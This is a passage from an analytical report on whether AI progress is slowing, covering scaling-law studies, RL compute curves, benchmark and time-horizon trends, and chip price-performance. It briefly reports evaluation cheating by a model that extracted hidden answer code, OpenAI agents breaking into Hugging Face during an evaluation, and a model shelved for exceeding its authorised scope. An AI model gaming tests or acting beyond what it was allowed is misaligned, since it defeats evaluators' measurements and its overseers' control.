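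### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested this with models of 1 billion parameters. A curve fitted to runs on up to 100 billion tokens correctly predicted the results of runs on 200 billion. Training only on rephrased web text was not significantly better than training on ordinary web text, but mixing synthetic and ordinary text was much better than using the synthetic text alone. A mix with one third synthetic textbook-style text overtook ordinary web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mix with two thirds did worse than web text.

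*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic and describes synthetic data as a scalable alternative to ordinary text. In its mathematical experiments, performance with synthetic text followed a predictable scaling law across model sizes, but the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens. That is less than a fifth of the 1.7 trillion tokens that would be optimal for a $10^{24}$ FLOP run under the corrected Chinchilla law. Both studies suggest that synthetic text extends the supply of human text, but neither found that it can replace human text without limit.

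### Whether lower loss means better performance

Experiments confirm that loss only loosely predicts performance on tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of training runs. Performance followed a simple, predictable function of loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret.

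The pattern also changed with the setup. Performance on one test of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one research group's models and an irregular one in another's, even though both groups used some of the same training text. On a reading-comprehension test, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether loss was measured on web text or computer code.

The 39% measures how often performance is predictable. Scaling does not necessarily fail on the other 61% of tasks, because a sudden improvement counts as unpredictable. Some trends also seemed to be missing only because the models compared had similar losses. One test of yes-or-no questions seemed to have no trend in such a group, but a trend appeared in a group whose losses varied more.

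*Small-Scale Experiments*, which shares two authors with that critique, relies on a stronger link between loss and capability. It cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have equal capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. The two results are compatible, because performance can depend entirely on loss without following a simple curve. The condition about data matters for forecasters, because if developers respond to a data shortage by changing what they train on, past relationships between loss and capability may no longer apply.

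### Small errors and long tasks

Short tests can also understate progress. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the case with a simple model. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps, that an AI system gets each step right with the same probability $p$, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The system then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this to one half gives the length that it completes half the time:

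$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

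Returns to compute still diminish, though. When errors are rare, the task length $n$ is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If the error rate fell in proportion to reducible loss, that would again take 49 times the compute, or 2.4 years at the current pace. (In the equation for the time horizon, $\gamma$ would be 0.178.) Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon doubled every seven months. If METR's tasks behave like chains of steps, the error rate must have fallen much faster than reducible loss, presumably because of post-training, longer reasoning and better methods. The formula also implies that if a system's accuracy per step stalled at 99.9%, its task length would stay at about 693 steps.

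To test real models, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tried four sizes of Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three of Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion).

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, and the larger models lasted for many more turns. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family, but they saw no sign of diminishing gains. Still, the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant per-turn accuracy of 95.5% would produce that result. The model's first-turn accuracy was well above this, so its accuracy must have declined over later turns.

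Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. The more errors Sinha and colleagues inserted into the record of earlier turns, the further accuracy fell at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant, but using extra inference compute to reason before answering removed the effect. It also greatly increased the number of steps models could complete in one turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while the reasoning model R1 completed over 100.

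### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

RL training needs a different kind of curve, because the usual measure is the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on a controlled study of it. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) They mostly trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

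$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^k}$$

$R$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $R_0$ is the share before RL training, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling. $C$ is the compute spent on RL training, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount that yields half the possible gain, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

In one comparison, the best recipe had a $k$ of about 2. With that value, a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 1% of the possible gain and ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 99%, so going from 1% to 99% takes a hundredfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Two increases of that size would cover that range if nothing else changed.

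Several other changes do raise the ceiling on RL performance. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems also raised it, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, though both slowed the early gains. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and beat the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. So if developers could no longer get better models from pre-training, they would lose one way of raising the ceiling for RL.

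Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and used it to forecast the next 50,000 correctly. However, forecasting one doubling of compute is only a modest test of whether performance has a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau typically appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. It compared the S-curve with a law that has no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount. Both fitted the data with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning.

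The law without a ceiling must eventually fail, because a model can't solve more than 100% of the problems. Before that point, whether more RL compute is worth buying depends heavily on which of the two laws holds, and data from the middle of the curve can't show which one does.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The identity for effective compute multiplies compute by a separate factor for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether that factor is separate from compute. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted a scaling law to each design, then calculated how much more compute the LSTM needed to reach the same loss.

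The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, most later refinements to transformers gave the same small benefit at every scale.

Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the methods they considered together made training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The move to transformers contributes a factor of 352, Hoffmann's better split of the budget 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only $10^{16}$ FLOP, the same methods might give a gain of just 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold.

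If this is right, a halt in compute growth would slow progress more than the identity implies, because much of the apparent progress in methods would stop too. Forecasters who assume that methods keep improving 2.8-fold a year on flat compute would be far too optimistic, unless researchers find another improvement as large as the transformer. Researchers might also struggle to recognise such an improvement, because a method that works well at large scale can look mediocre in a small test.

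*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case of this idea, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, even AI systems that automated AI research could make only limited gains without more compute, which would undercut software-only acceleration.

The evidence for the headline figure is limited. If the largest transformer was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, it used around $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 assumes the measured laws hold at about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, the scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. They also concede that better settings could shrink the gap between the designs. This matters because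 *Small-Scale Experiments* found that fitting an accurate law to models of this size requires testing hundreds of combinations of settings.

Historical data point the other way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 2.8-fold estimate, allowed the scaling exponents to vary over time and found negligible changes. But released models used more compute each year, so the historical data can hardly show whether progress came from a steady stream of new methods or from a few old ones that help more at larger scale. Controlled experiments can separate the two, but settling the question would require repeating Gundlach's comparison with much larger models.

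### How far the experiments reach

Public experiments are tiny by industry standards. The 1-billion-parameter models in the synthetic-data study used up to about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Gundlach and colleagues take as typical for a notable model in 2023. Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours for all their runs together. By their figures, pre-training alone took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, on older chips, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Developers have better evidence from their own experiments, but outsiders rarely see the results. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites estimates that experiments, not final training runs, account for most of the cost of developing a model.

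A successful extrapolation rules out a breakdown only over the range tested, because a fit cannot show a bend beyond its data. For RL training, that range is about a doubling of compute, or five months of progress at the frontier if compute grows fivefold a year. Pre-training researchers have attempted much longer extrapolations. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites one, Delphi, that goes 300 times past the fitted range, which is equivalent to three and a half years at the same growth rate.

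## The record of released models: have gains slowed?

Outsiders mostly judge returns at the largest scales by how good each new model is. This evidence covers much bigger training runs than the public experiments do, but developers change compute, data and methods at the same time.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, Reuters and The Information reported that bigger pre-training runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI and capitalism, collected the claims. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an influential advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The Information reported that employees who had used Orion, OpenAI's next large model, found it better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it might not have been better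 at coding. The Information's sources blamed a shortage of good text and said that synthetic text was making new models resemble older ones.

Most of this came from unnamed people. Sutskever spoke openly, but the newsletter points out that his new company had much less money than its rivals and stood to gain if people believed money mattered less.

The scaling law also predicted a smaller jump. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, whereas Orion reportedly used about ten times as much as GPT-4. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a 70-fold increase removes 53% of the reducible loss and a tenfold increase removes 34%. The employees' disappointment therefore doesn't show that returns had fallen below what the law predicts.

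The Obsolete Newsletter concluded that pre-training was plateauing but that AI as a whole was not, because OpenAI's o1 had just shown that longer reasoning could also raise performance. It still expected capabilities to improve more slowly than over the previous dozen years.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for it, 30 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's about six times in ten, a small advantage for the price.

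GPT-4.5 clearly did better on benchmarks than its smaller predecessors. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models tested on different ones. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on this index, 11 points more than the original GPT-4 and the highest of any non-reasoning model at the time. The gap between GPT-4 and the mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is only slightly larger, at 13 points. But OpenAI had already made a larger gain over GPT-4 with o1, a reasoning model released two months before GPT-4.5, which scored 142.7.

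GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with 150 points, 12 more than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less compute. People have explained this in opposite ways, and the scores fit both explanations. A sceptic can argue that OpenAI retreated from giant pre-training runs because the gains no longer justified the cost. OpenAI would also have made this choice if returns to pre-training were unchanged and RL training, still new and cheap, offered more improvement per dollar.

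GPT-5 looked less impressive next to o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. It scored 3 points higher than o3, slightly less than the gain of about 4 points expected from the trend at the time.

### The trends since then

The frontier has kept rising. These are some of the models that set records on the index:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
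| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Progress shows no sign of slowing within the later period. The record rose by 12 points in the year to December 2025 and by 7 in the next six months. In a separate analysis that splits the data at April 2024, Epoch AI estimates gains of 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

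The index's units are arbitrary, though, so a straight line doesn't prove that usefulness is growing steadily. The time horizon is more concrete because it measures the length of tasks that models can complete. The technologist Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time in METR's tests. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double roughly every four months.

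METR's direct measurements are broadly consistent with this. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, using more tasks. From the revised figures, *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

The series then reached the limit of what METR can reliably measure. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its task suite has too few tasks that long. Adding more takes a lot of specialist work. Having two people each complete fifty 32-hour tasks as a human baseline would alone take 3,200 hours.

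Scoring has become harder as well. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. A forecaster who compares two models scored under different rules could mistake the difference in scoring for a stall or an acceleration.

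*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version that METR released in November 2026, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

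Some benchmarks have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% in July 2025. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a score of 98% on a corrected version of the set for its Astra model, released in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score was below 1% in March 2026, and OpenAI claims 99.9% for Astra when the model uses software features that OpenAI designed. With the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models, Astra scored 62.7%, still a gain of more than 60 percentage points in six months.

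These results rule out a general stall in benchmark performance up to late 2026. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. But the evidence is mostly from programming and mathematics, where progress is easier because developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Once scores on a benchmark are close to 100%, it can no longer show whether progress continues.

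### What the gains cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, accepts that scores are rising but thinks the methods raising them are inefficient and will soon have little room left for further gains.

Ord's argument about RL training starts from how little a model learns from each attempt. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In RL training, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord concluded from the charts OpenAI published with o1 that RL compute had to grow about 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

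Developers could tolerate this inefficiency while RL was a tiny part of their budgets. In early 2026, Ord estimated that they could raise RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and about tenfold again after that. From then on, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total budget. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason. Ord expects noticeable slowing from 2027.

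He also worries about reliance on inference compute, because the cost of long reasoning recurs with every use and benchmarks that ignore cost don't show this. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is an example. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model came first on an index compiled by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, but took 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on average. It produced nearly four times as many tokens as the median model.

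Some newer evidence counts against Ord. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the opposite of improving performance through longer reasoning. OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Astra partly to large investments in pre-training, so it is apparently still pursuing bigger models. Both claims come from the seller and lack compute figures. High launch prices may also fall. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a $26.54 task will cost $2.65 within a year and a half. The controlled studies of RL also show that better recipes can raise the maximum performance it reaches.

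Whether rising costs cancel the gains from longer task horizons depends on how the value of AI work grows with its length. If a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much, the gains will disappear if costs more than double each time the horizon doubles. But longer tasks may be worth disproportionately more, because an AI system that finishes a whole project saves someone the work of dividing it up and checking the pieces. Rising scores in 2026 don't settle whether progress will slow, since Ord placed the slowdown in 2027 or later.

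### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and in April 2024 he argued that language models had reached diminishing returns. If he meant that capabilities would soon stop rising, the record since then shows he was wrong. His stronger argument is that models are still unreliable, making errors that a competent person would not, and that greater scale has not fixed this. Because of these errors, even a model that usually succeeds may be of little use to someone who cannot tell when it has failed.

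The time horizon can make this objection precise. If an AI system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as in the chain-of-steps model of Sinha and colleagues, then a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 5 hours 80% of the time. Naam gives a figure of 4 hours for Mythos Preview at that success rate, so this assumption is roughly right over this range. The same calculation gives 14 minutes at 99% success and less than a minute and a half at 99.9%, so a company that needs 99.9% reliability could reasonably find talk of 16-hour horizons absurd.

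But in this model, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. It is always 69 times shorter, or about six doublings behind. If the horizon doubles every four months, an AI system would take about two years to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time. The gap would then be as large as Marcus says, but not permanent. The calculation fails if some errors don't become rarer as models improve. No one has tested it at 99%, where a few faulty tasks in a benchmark would overwhelm the result.

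Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model still falls well behind people in important areas, but that the gaps no longer involve simple errors or hallucinations. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's own index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

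### Progress on real research

Naam bases his case on data from inside AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its agents complete real research tasks of different lengths, and he read the results as flat. Google and OpenAI have since published more data, and Naam now calculates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extrapolate METR's series from index scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

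Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

OpenAI's latest figures look much better than Naam's. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, and success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled. Both accounts can be right. If success declines with the logarithm of task length along an ordinary S-shaped (logistic) curve, the two reported success rates for each month are enough to fix the curve:

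| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks (reported) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks (reported) | 13% | 35% |
| Length completed half the time (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length completed 80% of the time (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon barely changes. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks that they used to fail, but only slightly more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because this calculation extrapolates from two points to much shorter tasks. Still, they show that the same data can look like rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate chosen.

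Another weakness of internal data is that the tasks change. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. METR avoided this problem by holding the task fixed in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

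Naam's data are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume benchmark horizons apply directly to real work. The data are weaker evidence of a stall, because OpenAI's own figures show substantial improvement at the 50% level within the year.

### Why rising scores don't prove that scaling works

Even if everyone agreed on how fast models are improving, the cause would remain uncertain. The record of released models shows the growth in capability, which is the left side of the equation for the time horizon, but not the separate terms on the right.

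The steady gain of 14 points a year on the index is compatible with high returns to compute and with returns less than half as large. If training compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved 2.8-fold, effective compute grew 14-fold, and each tenfold increase added about 12 points. If training compute only doubled and methods improved at the same 2.8-fold rate, each tenfold increase in effective compute added 19 points. If training compute grew fivefold but methods improved tenfold, it added 8. Longer reasoning at the time of use adds another unknown.

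Epoch AI separates the effect of more compute from that of better software by combining capability scores with data on each model's training compute. But developers of closed frontier models no longer publish their training compute, and estimates for the 2026 models are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

The method works better for open models. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their parameters. Epoch AI gives the 8-billion-parameter model 115.4 points, the 70-billion one 125.5 and the 405-billion one 129.0. That is nearly 11 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first step and fewer than 5 for the second. It looks like a breakdown, but with the amount of text fixed, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the second step should lower the loss by half as much per tenfold increase as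 the first. The diminishing gains are about what the law implies. (The comparison is rough, since the 90% interval for the smallest model is 17 points wide.)

METR estimates that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and thinks that AI-assisted research probably accounts for most of the difference. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

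### When developers hold models back

In 2026, analysts could no longer assume that developers released their best models soon after finishing them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its RL training for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

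At the current rate, the index rises about half a point in two weeks, so a delay of that length is too small to notice. A shelved model matters more, because it removes a data point that might have been a record. Someone who saw only public releases could mistake the gap for a technical limit, when the developer had the capability and chose not to sell it. Observers could also mistake a technical limit for a choice, because a company with a disappointing model has an incentive to give a more flattering reason for a delay.

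Including unreleased models can also change the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone fit an unchanged pace apart from one jump at Mythos, but that adding its internal models shows an acceleration. Other gaps in the record come from METR, which measures some models long after their release and skips others because its capacity is limited.

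### What a breakdown would look like

A stall would take a few months to distinguish from noise on the index. Recent frontier scores have a 90% interval of about 3 points either way, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by a little over 4 points. Against a pace of 14 points a year, a complete stall would be detectable after about four months, and a halving of the pace after about eight. Shorter gaps between records are normal, such as the 104 days after o1.

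The gap would also have to appear at several developers at once, including those that had not paused anything, and in their internal models as well as their public ones. It would have to appear on benchmarks where the best scores are still far below the maximum. It should also persist when evaluators hold the cost per task fixed, because developers could otherwise hide their models' weakness for a while by letting them reason for longer.

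All of that would establish that capabilities had stalled, but not that scaling had failed, because flat budgets could also cause a stall. A scaling-law breakdown would show up in a comparison of two models that a developer trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Developers routinely make this comparison before they commit to a large run, so they would probably know about a breakdown months before it appeared in public charts.

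## Hardware prices: is computation still getting cheaper?

Even if scaling laws hold, training runs will grow more slowly if a dollar stops buying more computation. Price trends differ for companies that buy, make and rent chips. Companies that bought AI chips in late 2025 got about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as buyers in early 2023. By one estimate, the price chipmakers pay per transistor has not fallen since 2011. Customers who rented chips by the hour got over a quarter less computation per dollar in March 2026 than five months earlier.

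### What buyers pay for chips

Epoch AI first measured the trend with 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. It divided each GPU's peak speed on 32-bit numbers by its price. This ratio grew at different rates for different groups of chips. The last row of the table is Epoch's much newer estimate, which uses a different method.

| Chips counted | Period | Doubling time of performance per dollar | Growth per year |
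|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 33% |
| GPUs common in AI research | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Best value on the market each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 26% |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 49% |

Epoch AI considered the estimate of about 2.5 years the most reliable of the early figures. The GPUs common in AI research seemed to improve faster, but that may be because researchers moved to better chips as they spent more.

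Epoch AI's 2026 estimate pools all the chips sold in a quarter, so chips that buyers spent more on count for more. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI spending in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the number of bits gives 16,000 trillion in both cases. Doubling a chip's speed by switching to numbers half as long therefore doesn't raise its performance on this measure, so changes in number format don't affect the trend.

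On this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which rose from a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to nearly four fifths a year later. New chips arrive in generations, so a flat year or two is weak evidence of a stall. An analyst who fitted a trend in mid-2024 could easily have mistaken the slow growth for one.

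Three years is a short period for a trend, but the 37-fold improvement from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 in 2025 also works out to about 49% a year. It's less clear that progress has sped up since the earlier study, because that study's 95% interval for GPUs common in AI research, 25% to 57% a year, includes 49%.

Epoch AI's estimate assigns one price to each chip for its whole life, except the H100 and its close relative the H200. Almost all measured progress therefore comes from buyers switching to newer chips, and if Nvidia raised the price of any other chip already on sale, the series would not show it. The estimate also takes performance from specification sheets, although real speed also depends on software, memory and the network between chips.

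A change in the mix of chips sold can also move the average, even if the chips themselves stay the same. In mid-2024, about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, which offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the mid-2024 average would have been 8% higher, so some of the later surge reflects the end of H20 sales.

The prices also cover only the chip or module, not the server around it. The usual public chart of this trend, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), likewise leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. The data stop at the end of 2025, so evidence on 2026 prices has to come from other sources.

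### What chips cost to make

A buyer's performance per dollar is the product of three ratios:

$$\frac{\text{performance}}{\text{price}} = \frac{\text{performance}}{\text{transistors}} \times \frac{\text{transistors}}{\text{production cost}} \times \frac{\text{production cost}}{\text{price}}$$

Moore's law originally described the middle ratio. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors per chip that gave the lowest cost per transistor was doubling at a regular pace. The familiar version, a doubling every two years, came later. For decades, manufacturers made transistors smaller and cheaper at the same time.

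In 2023 the magazine Asterisk argued that transistors had long ago stopped getting cheaper. It cited estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and had since risen back to roughly its 2005 level. Transistors were still shrinking, but each new manufacturing process was so expensive that it cancelled out the savings. These figures are one consultancy's estimates, since chipmakers rarely publish their costs.

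Asterisk also expected transistors to stop shrinking around 2030. Very small transistors need so little energy to switch that heat can flip them at random, and the light used to print circuits cannot produce details much finer than its wavelength. New materials could push back the heat limit, but making billions of tiny transistors on a chip is much harder than making one in a laboratory.

If the consultancy's estimate is right, cheaper transistors contributed nothing to the 37-fold improvement since 2016. The improvement must have come from getting more work out of each transistor, unless Nvidia also accepted a smaller profit margin. How much longer this can continue depends on what made the extra work possible.

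AI models spend most of their computation multiplying large grids of numbers, so a chip that devotes more of its area to specialised circuits for this job does more of it per transistor. Asterisk gives the example of Google's third-generation TPU, an AI chip that was two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100 even though Google used an older manufacturing process. Nvidia added dedicated multiplication circuits in 2017, so the comparison with the P100 includes a one-time gain. Designers can still refine these circuits, and Asterisk put the possible gain at up to tenfold, but once multiplication circuits fill most of a chip, there is little area left to convert.

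A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits, and it also moves half as much data. AI models tolerate the loss of precision surprisingly well. The choice of format can change the measured trend a lot. A 2019 estimate by Bergal, which Epoch AI cites, found that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, every 3 years for 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit numbers on chips that combine multiplication and addition in one step. Epoch AI distrusts the fastest figure because it comes from nine data points, and its own larger dataset showed no significant difference between 32 and 16 bits. Numbers can only be shortened so far, since going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and only two more remain before a number has a single bit.

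*Packaging.* Manufacturers can join several pieces of silicon so closely that they work as one chip, as Nvidia did with Blackwell, or stack them in layers. Asterisk forecast that this would raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. This route is the most repeatable because manufacturers can in principle keep adding layers, although taller stacks are harder to cool. But each layer adds to the manufacturing cost, so a chip with twice the silicon may cost twice as much. Packaging lowers the cost of computation mainly by reducing the time chips spend waiting for data.

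A fourth source of gains is lower profit margins. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Production therefore accounted for about a quarter of what customers paid. If competition forced Nvidia to sell at cost, performance per dollar would rise about fourfold, a one-time gain equal to three and a half years of progress at 49% a year.

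Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, not what an outside customer would pay. The GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin, which alone is large enough to explain the gap.

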